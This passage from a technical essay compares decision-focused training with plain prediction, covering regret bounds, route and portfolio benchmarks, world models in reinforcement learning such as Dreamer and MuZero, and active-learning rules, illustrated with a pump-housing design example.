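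For linear problems, plain prediction can have an even larger advantage. Hu and colleagues show that it depends on how often the two best options are nearly tied. Suppose the probability that they differ by less than $\delta$, without being exactly tied, is at most proportional to $\delta^\alpha$. If the model class contains the truth, the bounds on regret shrink as follows, ignoring logarithms:

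$$\text{plain prediction: } n^{-(1+\alpha)/2}, \qquad \text{decision-focused: } n^{-(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)}.$$

Typically $\alpha = 1$, for example when costs are linear in features that vary continuously. The rates are then $n^{-1}$ for plain prediction and $n^{-2/3}$ for training on decision quality, so a thousand times more data cuts the first bound by a factor of 1,000 and the second by a factor of 100. If near-ties can be arbitrarily common, $\alpha = 0$ and both rates are $n^{-1/2}$. The faster rate for plain prediction also requires that any model in the class with a small average error has a small error at almost every input. This rules out the narrow spikes that Berner and colleagues used to show how hard uniform accuracy is to achieve.

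Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that has one unknown number, $\theta$. The true cost per unit is $x$, between −1 and 1, and the decision is to use either −1 or 1 unit. The model predicts a cost of $x - \theta$, where the correct $\theta$ is 0, and the recorded costs contain noise. Least squares estimates $\theta$ by averaging over all the recorded costs. Decision-focused training cannot distinguish two values of $\theta$ that fall between the same neighbouring data points, because they lead to the same decisions on every example. In simulations with $n$ from 32 to 2,048 examples, regret fell roughly as $n^{-1.02}$ for least squares and $n^{-0.67}$ for decision-focused training. Without noise, least squares would find $\theta$ exactly from one example, while decision-focused training would still have some regret after any number of examples.

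### How large the gains are in practice

Lee and colleagues compared how well the methods find the lowest-cost route across a five-by-five grid with 40 roads. A linear model predicts each road's cost from five features, but the true costs are polynomials of the features, so the model is more misspecified when the polynomial's degree is higher. The table gives regret as a percentage of the lowest possible cost.

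| Degree of the true cost function | Squared error | SPO+ | PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.97 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 6.56 | 2.28 | 2.14 |
| 8 | 15.43 | 4.40 | 4.25 |

Decision-focused training cut regret by more than 70% at degree 8, but there was little room for improvement at degree 2. DBB, another decision-focused method, had a regret of 0.51% at degree 2, which was worse than squared error, and 14.83% at degree 8, which was hardly better.

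These tests changed the loss but kept the linear model. Hu and colleagues also changed the model, on a similar grid where the costs were polynomials of degree 5. With a linear model, SPO+ led to better routes than least squares, though they were still poor. With a model that included the correct polynomial terms, least squares did better. They also tried a flexible kernel model, which doesn't assume a particular formula for the costs. When this model was trained by least squares, its regret fell towards zero and was only slightly higher than that of the correct polynomial model. Its regret was higher when it was trained with SPO+. Part of that gap may come from computation, since SPO+ was so slow to optimise that the researchers had to use a different training method for samples above 500. Still, the kernel model trained without a goal led to much better routes than the linear model trained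 with one. This counts against premise 4 wherever engineers can use a more flexible model and have enough data to train it.

The gains also vary between problems. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (Jeon, Bae and colleagues, 2025) reports regret on a scale from 0 for the best decision to 1 for a very bad one. In dividing an advertising budget among websites, decision-focused training reduced regret from 0.425 to 0.163. In choosing an investment portfolio, it made no real difference (0.517, compared with 0.515 for plain prediction). In a simple knapsack problem, choosing the most valuable items that fit within a limit, regret fell from 0.258 to 0.190, but the standard errors were around 0.3, much larger than the drop.

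Lee and colleagues found a somewhat larger gain on portfolios of large American companies. PEAR had a regret of 85.4%, compared with 90.8% for squared error, but the standard deviation across its five runs was 6.9 percentage points. Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, also found only small differences between methods on portfolios. They explain that a limit on a portfolio's risk gives the set of allowed portfolios a smooth, curved boundary, so a small prediction error changes the decision only slightly, but in route planning a small error can send the driver down a completely different road.

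Several recent methods combine the two losses. Jeon and colleagues found that the prediction gradient was typically 10 to 1,000 times as long as the decision gradient, so it dominates if the two gradients are simply added. In the advertising problem, the two also often pointed in conflicting directions. Their method rescales both gradients to the same length and follows the direction halfway between them. A variant starts in that direction and gradually turns towards the decision gradient. Both versions reduced regret in the advertising problem to about 0.10, lower than either loss achieved alone. With 500 fake targets added to make the problem harder, the halfway version had a regret of 0.278, compared with 0.387 for decision-focused training and 0.577 for plain prediction. On portfolios, both versions scored 0.504, too close to the other methods to be clearly better.

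### When the goal changes after training

A decision-focused predictor can lose its advantage when people use it for a different decision. Lee and colleagues tested this without retraining their models. For the route problem, they trained on trips between two opposite corners of the grid and tested on trips between the other two. For the knapsack problem, they trained with a limit of 50% of the items' total weight and then changed the limit. The table shows the results at degree 8, again as percentages of the best possible result.

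| Task | Squared error | SPO+ | PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route, same corners as in training | 15.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Route, other two corners | 14.0 | 43.4 | 21.4 |
| Knapsack, 50% limit as in training | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Knapsack, 30% limit | 4.3 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Knapsack, 90% limit | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.2 |

On the new routes, SPO+ had about three times the regret of squared error. The reversal also appeared at degree 2, where the linear model was nearly adequate: SPO+'s regret rose from 0.12% to 9.38%, while squared error's stayed at 0.14%. Lee and colleagues suggest that decision-focused methods memorise good paths instead of learning costs that carry over to other trips. The new trips begin and end at the two corners unused in training. Roads near those corners are rarely on the cheapest route during training, so errors in their costs add little to the decision loss.

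The knapsack results are better for decision-focused training. PEAR kept its lead at both new limits, and SPO+ kept its lead at 30% but lost it at 90%. Lee and colleagues think this is because the choice depends mainly on the items' ranking by value, which stays useful when the limit changes. On portfolios, the order reversed again. The researchers trained the predictors without short selling (betting that a share will fall), then allowed short positions of up to 10% of the portfolio in any one share. PEAR's regret was then 124.1%, compared with 119.9% for squared error, and the gap grew as they raised the limit.

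These changes are mild because the costs, values and returns that the models predict still matter to the new decision. A pump predictor trained only on choices that keep the seal cool might have learned nothing about the wall's stiffness, and a later customer who needs a stiff wall would have to pay for retraining. Gong and colleagues' derivative-trained networks did not need such retraining.

Wan and Liu's method depends less on the particular decision. It uses two facts about every problem whose cost is linear in the decision. Multiplying all the predicted costs by the same positive number doesn't change the decision, and multiplying all the true costs by a number multiplies the regret by that number. Their loss, called WISE, is

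$$\ell_{\mathrm{WISE}}(\hat c, c) = \lVert c\rVert\;\left\lVert \hat c - \frac{c}{\lVert c\rVert}\right\rVert^2.$$

The method trains the model to predict the relative sizes of the costs and gives more weight to examples where the costs are large. The formula doesn't include the allowed decisions, so a developer could use one trained model for many routes over the same roads. Training also doesn't require an optimiser, which made it 4 to 100 times faster than the decision-focused methods in Wan and Liu's route tests. The method's regret was lower than theirs when the linear model was close to correct and competitive when it was badly misspecified.

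This generality has limits, because the trained model no longer predicts actual costs. A manufacturer could use it to find out which housing is cheaper, but not whether either fits the customer's budget. The two facts also do not hold for many engineering goals, such as keeping a seal below 120 °C, where the decision depends on the actual temperature.

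## World models in control: accurate prediction and good action

Robots and game-playing programs act on predictions many times in a row, so they are a good test of whether better predictions lead to better choices. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards a policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. In the model-based version, the agent records the results of its actions and uses them to train a world model to predict the next state. It can then plan, by simulating many sequences of actions and carrying out the start of the best one, or train a policy on simulated experience. Either way, it then acts in the real environment, collects more data and repeats the cycle.

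Developers usually train the model for accurate prediction alone. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard justification. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and $R$ per step, and a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now. Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's average excess logarithmic penalty over a perfect forecaster. For the policy that collected the data, the predicted and true total rewards differ by at most

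$$\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

A sufficiently accurate model is therefore safe to use, but the required accuracy is very high. With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the total reward can't exceed 100, and guaranteeing it to within 1 requires an $\varepsilon$ of about five billionths. Wei and colleagues add that limited model capacity can keep $\varepsilon$ above zero however much data there is. The bound also loosens as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data, which it must do for the agent to improve.

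### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They used two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged "half-cheetah" run. They gathered 1,000 trained models for the first task and 2,400 for the second. For each model, they compared the reward a planner earned using it with the likelihood it gave to the state transitions in a test set.

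Models that assigned higher likelihood to transitions from expert runs tended to achieve more reward. This relationship weakened as the test set covered more of the possible states, and was no longer clear on data from the whole range. Accuracy averaged over the whole range was therefore a poor guide to reward. However, these models had learned from the agent's own runs, so the comparison doesn't show how a model trained on the whole range would perform.

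Another of their experiments comes closer to that. They trained cart-and-pole models on 16,807 points spaced evenly over the states and actions. Models that predicted a single next state, trained on squared error, never reached full performance. Models that predicted a distribution did better, but the reward achieved with them peaked and then declined while their error on held-out data was still slowly falling.

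Lambert and colleagues also made a bad model on purpose. They started with one that earned a reward of 176, out of a maximum of about 180. They then used a search program to adjust its last layer, which held about 1% of the parameters, so as to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. This proves that a model can match another's likelihood and still earn much less reward, but ordinary training doesn't search for such models.

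As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues weighted each training point by $e^{-d}$, up to a constant, where $d$ is its distance from an expert's path through the task. This improved control when data were scarce. Training only on points very close to the path made control worse, because the planner strays from the path and then needs predictions for states away from it. The method also requires the best path in advance, which an agent still learning the task doesn't have. Weighting by reward would be easier, but they expect it to concentrate accuracy near the target and neglect the states that lead there.

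*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) went further and trained the model and the policy on one shared objective. In an environment with chance events, the best model by this objective multiplies the true probability of each course of events by its total reward, then rescales. If two outcomes are equally likely and bring rewards of 1 and 9, the model gives them probabilities of 10% and 90%. This doesn't mislead the agent, because the method corrects the reward for the difference between the model and reality. But the model would give a wrong answer about how likely the better outcome is, so this kind of focus would make it unfit for use as an oracle.

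### Models that leave out most of the state

Focus needn't distort the probabilities that matter. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define what a model may safely leave out. Planners repeatedly compute an update of the form

$$\mathcal T_\pi v(s) = \mathbb E\big[r + \gamma\, v(s')\big],$$

where $s$ is the current state, $\pi$ the policy, $r$ the next reward, $s'$ the next state and $v$ a function that assigns each state a value. Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions, if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

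Suppose a controller sets a pump to half or full speed each hour. The state consists of the pump's seal, which is cool or hot, and 20 indicator lights that blink at random, giving about 2.1 million states. The reward depends only on the seal and the speed. A cool seal has a 10% chance of being hot an hour later at half speed and a 30% chance at full speed. If a cool seal is worth 10 and a hot one 0, the expected value of the next state is 9 at half speed and 7 at full speed. A model with only two states, cool and hot, gives the same values, as does a model that predicts the seal correctly but predicts that every light will always be off. Both models match the true system's expected values for any policy and function that depend only on the seal.

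Now suppose a maintenance engineer cares whether the seventh light is on. Neither model is any use for that. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions shrinks the set of equivalent models until, at most, only the true model is left. (Others have since proved something related, that an agent competent at enough different goals must contain a world model.)

They also prove that maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when the model class contains one. In experiments with models of limited capacity, they compared the two kinds of training on two small grid problems and on the cart and pole. Value-equivalent training led to better policies, and on the grid problems its advantage was largest when capacity was lowest, as premise 1 would suggest. Decision losses show the same pattern. For the cart and pole, however, they used randomly generated neural networks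 as the functions instead of taking functions from the task, and value-equivalent training still beat maximum likelihood. Some of the gain therefore came from matching the model to the kind of planner that would use it, without reference to the planner's task.

### MuZero and Dreamer

MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays board games and Atari video games, is the best-known model of this kind. It learns to predict rewards, values and the moves its search selects. It isn't trained to reproduce the screen, so its internal state can leave out whatever doesn't affect those predictions.

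The Dreamer systems take the opposite approach. An encoder compresses each image into an internal state, and the model predicts how that state changes. A decoder is trained to reconstruct the whole image from the internal state, and a separate part predicts the reward. The policy then learns from simulated sequences of internal states.

The usual objection to reconstruction is that it rewards a model for reproducing the background but barely penalises it for losing a small moving object. In an image of 64 by 64 pixels, a one-pixel ball gets 1/4,096 of the loss. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, erasing a white ball from a black background adds the same squared error as being wrong by 1/64 at every pixel. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced the second Dreamer, gives a likely example. The system did about as well as earlier agents or better on most of 55 Atari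 games, with Video Pinball as the exception. The researchers guess, without having tested it, that the reconstruction loss didn't encourage a useful representation because the ball, the most important object in the game, is a single pixel.

The same experiments provide strong evidence for reconstruction. The researchers stopped either the image error or the reward error from shaping the internal state and left the rest of the system unchanged.

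| Change to training | Games better | Games worse | Games about equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images no longer shape the internal state | 3 | 51 | 1 |
| Rewards no longer shape the internal state | 15 | 22 | 18 |

Removing the reward signal hardly changed the agent's average score, but the agent learned almost nothing without the image signal. The researchers suggest that a representation not tied to past rewards may carry over better to new situations. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports the same test on 14 varied tasks with the third version, DreamerV3, whose performance again depended mainly on reconstruction. DreamerV3 also beat MuZero on Atari with a fraction of the computation, though the two systems differ in too many ways for this to show which kind of training is better.

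A plausible reason for the result is that rewards carry little information. An agent may play for minutes before it scores, while every frame gives thousands of numbers to learn from. A model can therefore learn the important variables sooner from a loss that covers everything than from one that covers only those variables. Capacity still mattered, since DreamerV3 scored higher and needed less experience as it grew from 12 million to 400 million parameters.

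These results are weaker evidence for unfocused training than they look. Although the loss was general, the agent collected its own data while pursuing reward, so the model's training data contained more and more of the states that good play leads to.

### General models in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems separate the world model from the reward more cleanly. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, which learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recordings, without interacting with the game during training. The developers first trained a network to predict the video from the players' mouse and keyboard actions, with no rewards. Then they added parts that predict actions and rewards for 20 tasks, and trained them alongside video prediction. Finally, they froze the shared network and improved the policy in simulated play.

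The resulting agent made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of its hour-long games and an iron one in 29%. It found diamonds in 0.7%, making it the first agent to do so from recordings alone. An agent built on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model, made the iron pickaxe in 11%. People could also play inside the world model, where they completed 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. The new model's weakness was a familiar one, in that items in the player's inventory were sometimes unclear or changed over time. These items take up little of the screen but determine what the player can build.

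Rewards did shape Dreamer 4's shared network during the second stage, so the finished agent isn't a pure case of general training. But two of the developers' precautions are relevant to oracles. First, the network's predictions can't depend directly on the task, because information flows from the world model to the policy but not from the policy to the world model. Second, half of the second-stage data consisted of sequences in which a player accomplished one of the tasks. The developers trained the video prediction only on the other half, a uniform sample, to avoid the optimistic predictions that a model would learn from seeing mostly successes.

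*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, trains a model without rewards. The model learns from recorded images and actions to predict the next internal state instead of the next image. A second term in the loss keeps the internal states spread out, because otherwise the network could give every image the same state and predict perfectly. The goal is given only at planning time, as an image of the desired result, and the planner searches for actions whose predicted final state is close to that image's state.

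With only 15 million parameters, LeWorldModel did better than two other reward-free models at pushing a block into position and at moving a two-jointed arm. One of the two was slightly better at moving a cube with a robot arm, and both were better at a simple navigation task. A small network could predict the pushed block's angle from LeWorldModel's internal state almost perfectly. In the cube task, however, reconstructed images suggest that the internal state lost some information about the angle of the robot's hand. Maes and colleagues note that the method needs data covering the environment well and plans only over short horizons.

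Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, used a model of this type to improve a pretrained robot policy. They added reconstruction back to make the internal state retain visual information, not to produce images for the policy. A separate detector supplied the reward by classifying predicted states as successful or not. On a set of long manipulation tasks, the robot succeeded 71.2% of the time, compared with 64.4% for a method that generates full images and used far more powerful hardware.

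| System | Did rewards shape the model's internal state? | Where else a purpose entered |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Yes, along with values and moves | The agent's own play |
| DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 | Yes, but images mattered far more | The agent's own play |
| Dreamer 4 | Only after pretraining | Recordings of people playing |
| LeWorldModel | No | A goal image, during planning |
| Tang and colleagues' system | No | A success detector and a pretrained policy |

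The last two rows are the clearest evidence that a model trained without rewards can support good control, though their tasks are much simpler than Minecraft.

### Where general models fail

Large video generators are the most general world models, but their visual quality has not made them good for control. *World-in-World* (2025) tested world models by whether they helped agents complete tasks, and found that visual quality alone didn't guarantee success. Following the agent's actions faithfully mattered more, and further training on recorded actions and their results helped more than switching to a better video generator. In *WorldArena* (2026), the commercial models Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 produced the best-looking video but showed only limited gains on robot-specific measures. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, likewise calls visual plausibility a weak proxy for usefulness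 in control. The gains from further training on action data suggest that these models mostly lacked examples of what actions do, though uniform weighting may also be part of the problem.

Visual clutter is a better test of premise 3. Islam and Huber (2026), in *TaskSense*, argue that standard benchmarks don't reveal the problem because their backgrounds don't move. Their model learns a mask that removes parts of each image before encoding, and it reconstructs only what remains. To stop the mask from removing everything, they also train the network to infer the agent's action from successive images. The model was competitive with DreamerV3 on ordinary control tasks and consistently better when the scenes contained distractions. So reconstruction does lose important things when the images contain enough irrelevant detail.

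The agent's own actions, rather than its reward, guide this mask. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) tested what such a signal retains by training the same kind of model on a moving triangle while varying which of the triangle's movements the agent controlled. The model's internal state kept the triangle's position but lost its orientation when the agent controlled only position, and kept both when the agent also controlled rotation. Other methods use neither reconstruction nor action prediction. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) matched Dreamer on the survival game Crafter by predicting internal states, where earlier models without reconstruction had done worse. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) reports promising small-scale results in cluttered scenes from a loss that favours information about the future.

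These methods count against premise 4, since they supply focus without a goal. But a signal based on the agent's actions doesn't train a model to keep information about things the agent can't influence, such as the wind, even when they matter. In design, a network could infer the wall thickness from the wall's temperature and still discard information about the seal.

Changing the task exposes what a model has left out. Lambert and colleagues took models trained while the agent was keeping the cart near one position and asked the planner to balance the pole elsewhere. Control stayed good nearby but got worse farther away, because the training data were thin there, even though the loss did not favor the old position. Dreamer 4 coped better with a different kind of change. Its developers supplied action records only for Minecraft's ordinary world, and video without actions for its two other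 dimensions, which look very different. In those dimensions the model still got 76% to 80% of the improvement in picture accuracy that full action records would have given. When the developers left out that video too, predictions there were poor. MuZero's training gives no reason to expect this flexibility, because a model that is value equivalent for one game's score may have dropped information that another score depends on.

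### From control to design

A design search usually needs only one prediction per candidate, which makes it easier than control in one respect. An agent that simulates 50 steps feeds each prediction into the next, so errors build up. If every step adds an error of 1 unit and enlarges the existing error by 5%, the total after 50 steps is about 209 units. A surrogate that maps a housing directly to its steady temperatures predicts only once. Part of the gap between prediction and control that Lambert and colleagues measured may come from error build-up, which wouldn't affect such a surrogate.

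But a controller can correct for prediction errors as it acts. LeWorldModel's planner carries out only the first few actions, observes the result and plans again. With a new observation every five steps, the error in the example is at most about 5.5 units. An engineer can get a similar correction only by running the solver or building a prototype, so a model that is good enough for controlling a robot may not be good enough for approving a pump design.

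Most pixels in a camera image are irrelevant to the task, whereas a surrogate's outputs are physical quantities that constrain one another. Background detail is therefore likely to cause fewer problems in engineering, although the empty air around an aircraft can still dominate an accuracy score.

The control research closest to engineering design uses a world model to give each candidate policy a single overall rating. *ProWorld* (2026) compared simulated and real success rates for 12 combinations of policy and task. The correlation was 0.95, compared with 0.67 and 0.33 for two other world models. The sample is small, and some of the correlation may only reflect that certain tasks are harder for every policy. The model also overrated bad policies. On the fitted line, a policy that never succeeded in reality would have succeeded about 18% of the time in simulation. Adding recordings of failures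 to the training data reduced this to about 11%.

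## Choosing which data to collect, with and without a goal

A purpose can also shape a predictor through its training data. In active learning, a program chooses which data to collect during training. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which the program selects an input, obtains its correct output and updates the model. For the pump, an input is a housing, and obtaining the output means running the simulator for a day. The program picks the candidate housing that an acquisition rule scores highest. Only some acquisition rules depend on what the engineer wants from the pump.

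### Where 20 simulations would go

Suppose the engineer can run only 20 simulations and varies only the position of one cooling rib, from 0 to 100 mm along the housing. The seal is coolest (104 °C) when the rib is at 62 mm, and it stays below its 120 °C limit when the rib is between 32 and 92 mm, but the engineer doesn't know this yet. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted temperature and a standard deviation for every position. The standard deviation is small near past simulations and grows with distance from them.

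The engineer could choose each simulation to reduce the surrogate's average variance over all positions as much as possible. If the surrogate's settings are fixed, the variance depends on where the engineer has sampled but not on the temperatures found there, as *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) points out. The engineer could therefore plan all 20 positions in advance. They would be roughly 5 mm apart, and about eight of them would fall where the seal overheats. This rule has no design goal, since it treats hot and cool seals the same way.

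To find the coolest seal, engineers often use expected improvement, the average amount by which a new simulation would beat the best result so far. Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, gives the formula. If the best temperature so far is $b$ and the surrogate predicts $\hat T$ with standard deviation $s$, it is

$$\mathrm{EI} = (b-\hat T)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{b-\hat T}{s}\right) + s\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{b-\hat T}{s}\right),$$

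where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. The score rises when the prediction is cooler and when it is less certain.

The rule is unreliable with very little data, so the engineer starts with simulations at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 mm. The coolest results are 106.6 °C at 50 mm and 107.0 °C at 75 mm, so the next few simulations fall between those positions and close in on 62 mm. Once the surrogate is nearly certain about that stretch, the expected improvement there is small and the rule moves on to other gaps. Vazquez and Bect (2007), in *Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm*, prove that under mild conditions the samples eventually come arbitrarily close to every position. Expected improvement therefore doesn't permanently exclude any position, but the order in which it explores them matters a lot with only 20 simulations.

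If the engineer instead wants to know which housings are safe, the best places to sample are where the surrogate leaves the most doubt about whether the seal exceeds 120 °C. The five starting simulations show that the temperature crosses this limit between 25 and 50 mm and again between 75 and 100 mm. A simple method is to simulate the midpoint of each interval and keep the half that contains the crossing. Repeating this with the other 15 simulations locates both crossings to within 0.2 mm. Thirteen of the 15 are within 2.5 mm of a crossing, and none is near the coolest position. The method uses the limit but doesn't favour safe housings over unsafe ones.

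The rules can also disagree about the same candidates. Suppose the coolest seal so far is at 106 °C and the surrogate makes these predictions for three new housings:

| Housing | Predicted temperature | Standard deviation | Expected improvement | Chance that the seal is on the other side of 120 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 105 °C | 1 °C | 1.08 °C | Almost 0% |
| B | 110 °C | 6 °C | 0.91 °C | 5% |
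| C | 121 °C | 3 °C | Almost 0 °C | 37% |

An engineer looking for the coolest seal would simulate A, and one checking safety would simulate C. Housing B has the most uncertain prediction, so it would be selected by choosing the most uncertain candidate, a common strategy in active learning according to *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010). If B's standard deviation were 8 °C, its expected improvement would be 1.58 °C, and the engineer looking for the coolest seal would simulate B instead of A.

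### Sampling for a model of a whole field

These rules score the uncertainty of a single number, but a surrogate for a whole field predicts thousands of them. Parekh and Bekemeyer use shocks to illustrate this difficulty. Shocks are abrupt jumps in pressure that form over a wing near the speed of sound, and a surrogate can miss one entirely while predicting the overall flow well.

Suppose a surrogate's pressure coefficient is wrong by 0.3 at a shock covering 1% of the wing and exactly right elsewhere. Its root-mean-square error is 0.03, the same as that of a surrogate that is wrong by 0.03 everywhere. Scoring surrogates by their largest error would reveal the missed shock, but one bad mesh point could then affect the score more than a shock does. Parekh and Bekemeyer consider the choice of score an open question.

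They tested a partial solution on a NASA research aircraft, varying the turbulence, angle of attack, Reynolds number and speed. A graph neural network predicted pressure and friction over the whole surface, while a Gaussian process predicted only lift and drag. Starting from 30 spread-out simulations, they added 30 more, one at a time. They compared four acquisition rules, each of which also favoured likely flight conditions:

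- the Gaussian process's uncertainty about the drag
- the network's uncertainty, estimated by randomly switching off parts of it and measuring how much the predicted drag varied
- the Gaussian process's uncertainty plus the difference between its drag and the drag computed from the network's predicted field
- the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart the two models' probability distributions for the drag are

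The network's uncertainty stayed high and erratic when it guided the sampling. The table gives the network's error in the pressure coefficient after 60 simulations for the other sampling rules and for even spacing.

| How the researchers chose the simulations | Pressure error |
|---|---|
| All 60 spread evenly | 0.0345 |
| Last 30 by the Gaussian process's uncertainty | 0.0627 |
| Last 30 by that uncertainty plus the difference in drag | 0.0225 |
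| Last 30 by the divergence | 0.0203 |

Choosing simulations to improve only the Gaussian process gave a pressure error 82% larger than even spacing did, but it was the fastest way to learn lift and drag. The Gaussian process reached the accuracy targets for both within 10 added simulations, or 40 in total, whereas with even spacing it needed about 80. The rules that compared the two models took 23 to 30 added simulations to reach those targets, but they reduced the pressure error by 35% and 41% compared with even spacing. The resulting networks also predicted the positions of the shocks accurately. In the rule that adds the difference in drag, that difference dominated the later choices and led to more simulations at high speeds and high angles of attack.

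The study's title calls the sampling "goal-driven", but all of these rules select conditions where the drag is uncertain or the two models' drag predictions differ, rather than conditions with low drag. The comparison can also miss a misplaced shock that leaves the drag unchanged. The test set had only 20 flight conditions, so the small difference between the two best rules may be due to chance.

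### Sampling where the best decision switches

Liu argues that the most informative data for a decision lie near the point where the best choice changes. In the earlier example of a driver choosing between two routes, that point is near $x = 1$, so only 0 to 2 matters in the full range from 0 to 8. With uniform sampling, about 5 of 20 recorded trips would fall between 0 and 2. The rest would improve the cost prediction where the better route is already clear.

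With the costs used earlier, fitting a least-squares line only to trips between 0 and 2 puts the switch between routes at 1.5 instead of 4. The average cost of a trip falls from 0.75 to 0.59, close to the best possible 0.56. The training loss is still ordinary squared error, so focused data alone produces most of the benefit of decision-focused training. But the new line predicts a cost of −18.5 at $x = 8$, which would badly mislead anyone who wanted the actual cost.

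To focus this way, a program has to find the switching point while it collects data. Liu gives a test for when to stop sampling a particular case. Suppose that, with high probability, the true average costs lie within a distance $r$ of the predicted ones. If the nearest point where the decision would change is farther than $r$ from the prediction, more data can't change the decision. For two options with predicted costs $\hat c_A$ and $\hat c_B$, that point is $|\hat c_A-\hat c_B|/\sqrt2$ away from the prediction.

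For example, suppose a manufacturer predicts lifetime costs of \$5,000 and \$8,000 for two housings. The distance is about \$2,120, so an $r$ of \$1,500 is small enough to settle the choice. For a customer with predicted costs of \$6,000 and \$6,400, the distance is about \$283. Since $r$ typically shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, reducing it enough to settle that choice could take about 28 times as much data.

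Liu, Grigas and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning For Contextual Linear Optimization*, turned this idea into an algorithm that, after a warm-up period, collects data only for cases close to a switching point. They prove that it needs less data than ordinary training under certain conditions, one of which is that near-ties are rare enough. They also cite a 2006 proof that, without assumptions of this kind, active learning can't guarantee an advantage on noisy data. In experiments on pricing and route planning, their method produced better decisions from the same amount of data.

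*Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fact as the WISE loss, that multiplying all the predicted costs by one positive number doesn't change the decision. Its method therefore divides each vector of predicted costs by its length before measuring how much candidate models disagree. After this scaling, a model that predicts costs of 5 and 8 for two housings agrees with one that predicts 10 and 16. A model that predicts 6 and 7 still disagrees with one that predicts 7 and 6, and this disagreement would change which housing is chosen. The paper proves that the method can stop collecting data earlier than one based on plain prediction uncertainty, provided there is a clear gap in decision quality between the best candidate models and the rest. In tests on diagnosing heart disease and assigning tasks to language models, it matched the decision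 quality of other methods with substantially less data.

Samples taken near a switching point are less useful if the engineer later faces a different decision. If a new customer needs the pump's seal below 110 °C, the crossings move to about 44 and 80 mm. Both are more than 5 mm from any simulation the engineer ran to find the 120 °C crossings. Evenly spaced simulations would have included one within about 2.5 mm of each.

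### Focusing on questions without preferring an answer

Prediction-oriented active learning chooses data to reduce uncertainty about the questions people will ask. An older rule, BALD, chooses the data expected to reveal the most about the model's parameters, and Bickford Smith and colleagues show that such data can be useless for prediction. In their example, a program samples a function at points ever farther from the range of interest. As the points move away, the information they give about the parameters grows without limit while the information they give about that range shrinks to zero. Similarly, the engineer could simulate housings with walls one metre thick, then two, then three, and keep learning about the surrogate's parameters while learning almost nothing about a pump that anyone would build.

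Their alternative is expected predictive information gain:

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x)=\mathbb E_{x_*,\,y}\big[H(y_*\mid x_*)-H(y_*\mid x_*,x,y)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a candidate simulation and $y$ its possible result, $x_*$ is a random question of the kind people will ask and $y_*$ its answer, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The score is the average amount by which the simulation would reduce uncertainty about the answers. If a result and an answer are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, this amount is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$. A simulation with a correlation of 0.9 scores 0.83 and one with 0.3 scores 0.05, however uncertain each result is.

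In one of Bickford Smith and colleagues' tests, a program could choose from 100,000 unlabelled points. BALD did far worse than random selection because it favoured extreme points, while EPIG did well. EPIG's advantage over BALD was largest when the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and the available images included all ten digits. It still did well on this task when the program didn't know which images the test would use. These experiments all involved classification, so they don't show how much EPIG would help with engineering simulations. *When, Where, How* (2026) adapts the method to pretrained tabular models, which learn from examples in their input without retraining.

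For the pump, the engineer could specify that all questions will concern aluminium housings with walls 4 to 6 mm thick. EPIG would favour simulations informative about those housings, including some of closely related housings outside that range. With a Gaussian process whose settings are fixed, EPIG's choices don't depend on whether the seals turn out hot or cool. EPIG would select the same simulations if a customer wanted the hottest seal instead of the coolest, whereas expected improvement would select different ones.

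*Active Learning and Bayesian Optimization* (2023) calls both kinds of method "goal-driven", in the sense that each collects data for a purpose. If "goal" can mean a range of questions, it is easier to defend premise 4, that a goal has to supply the focus, but harder to defend premise 5, because a range of questions isn't a preference about the answers.

### When focus can't save simulations

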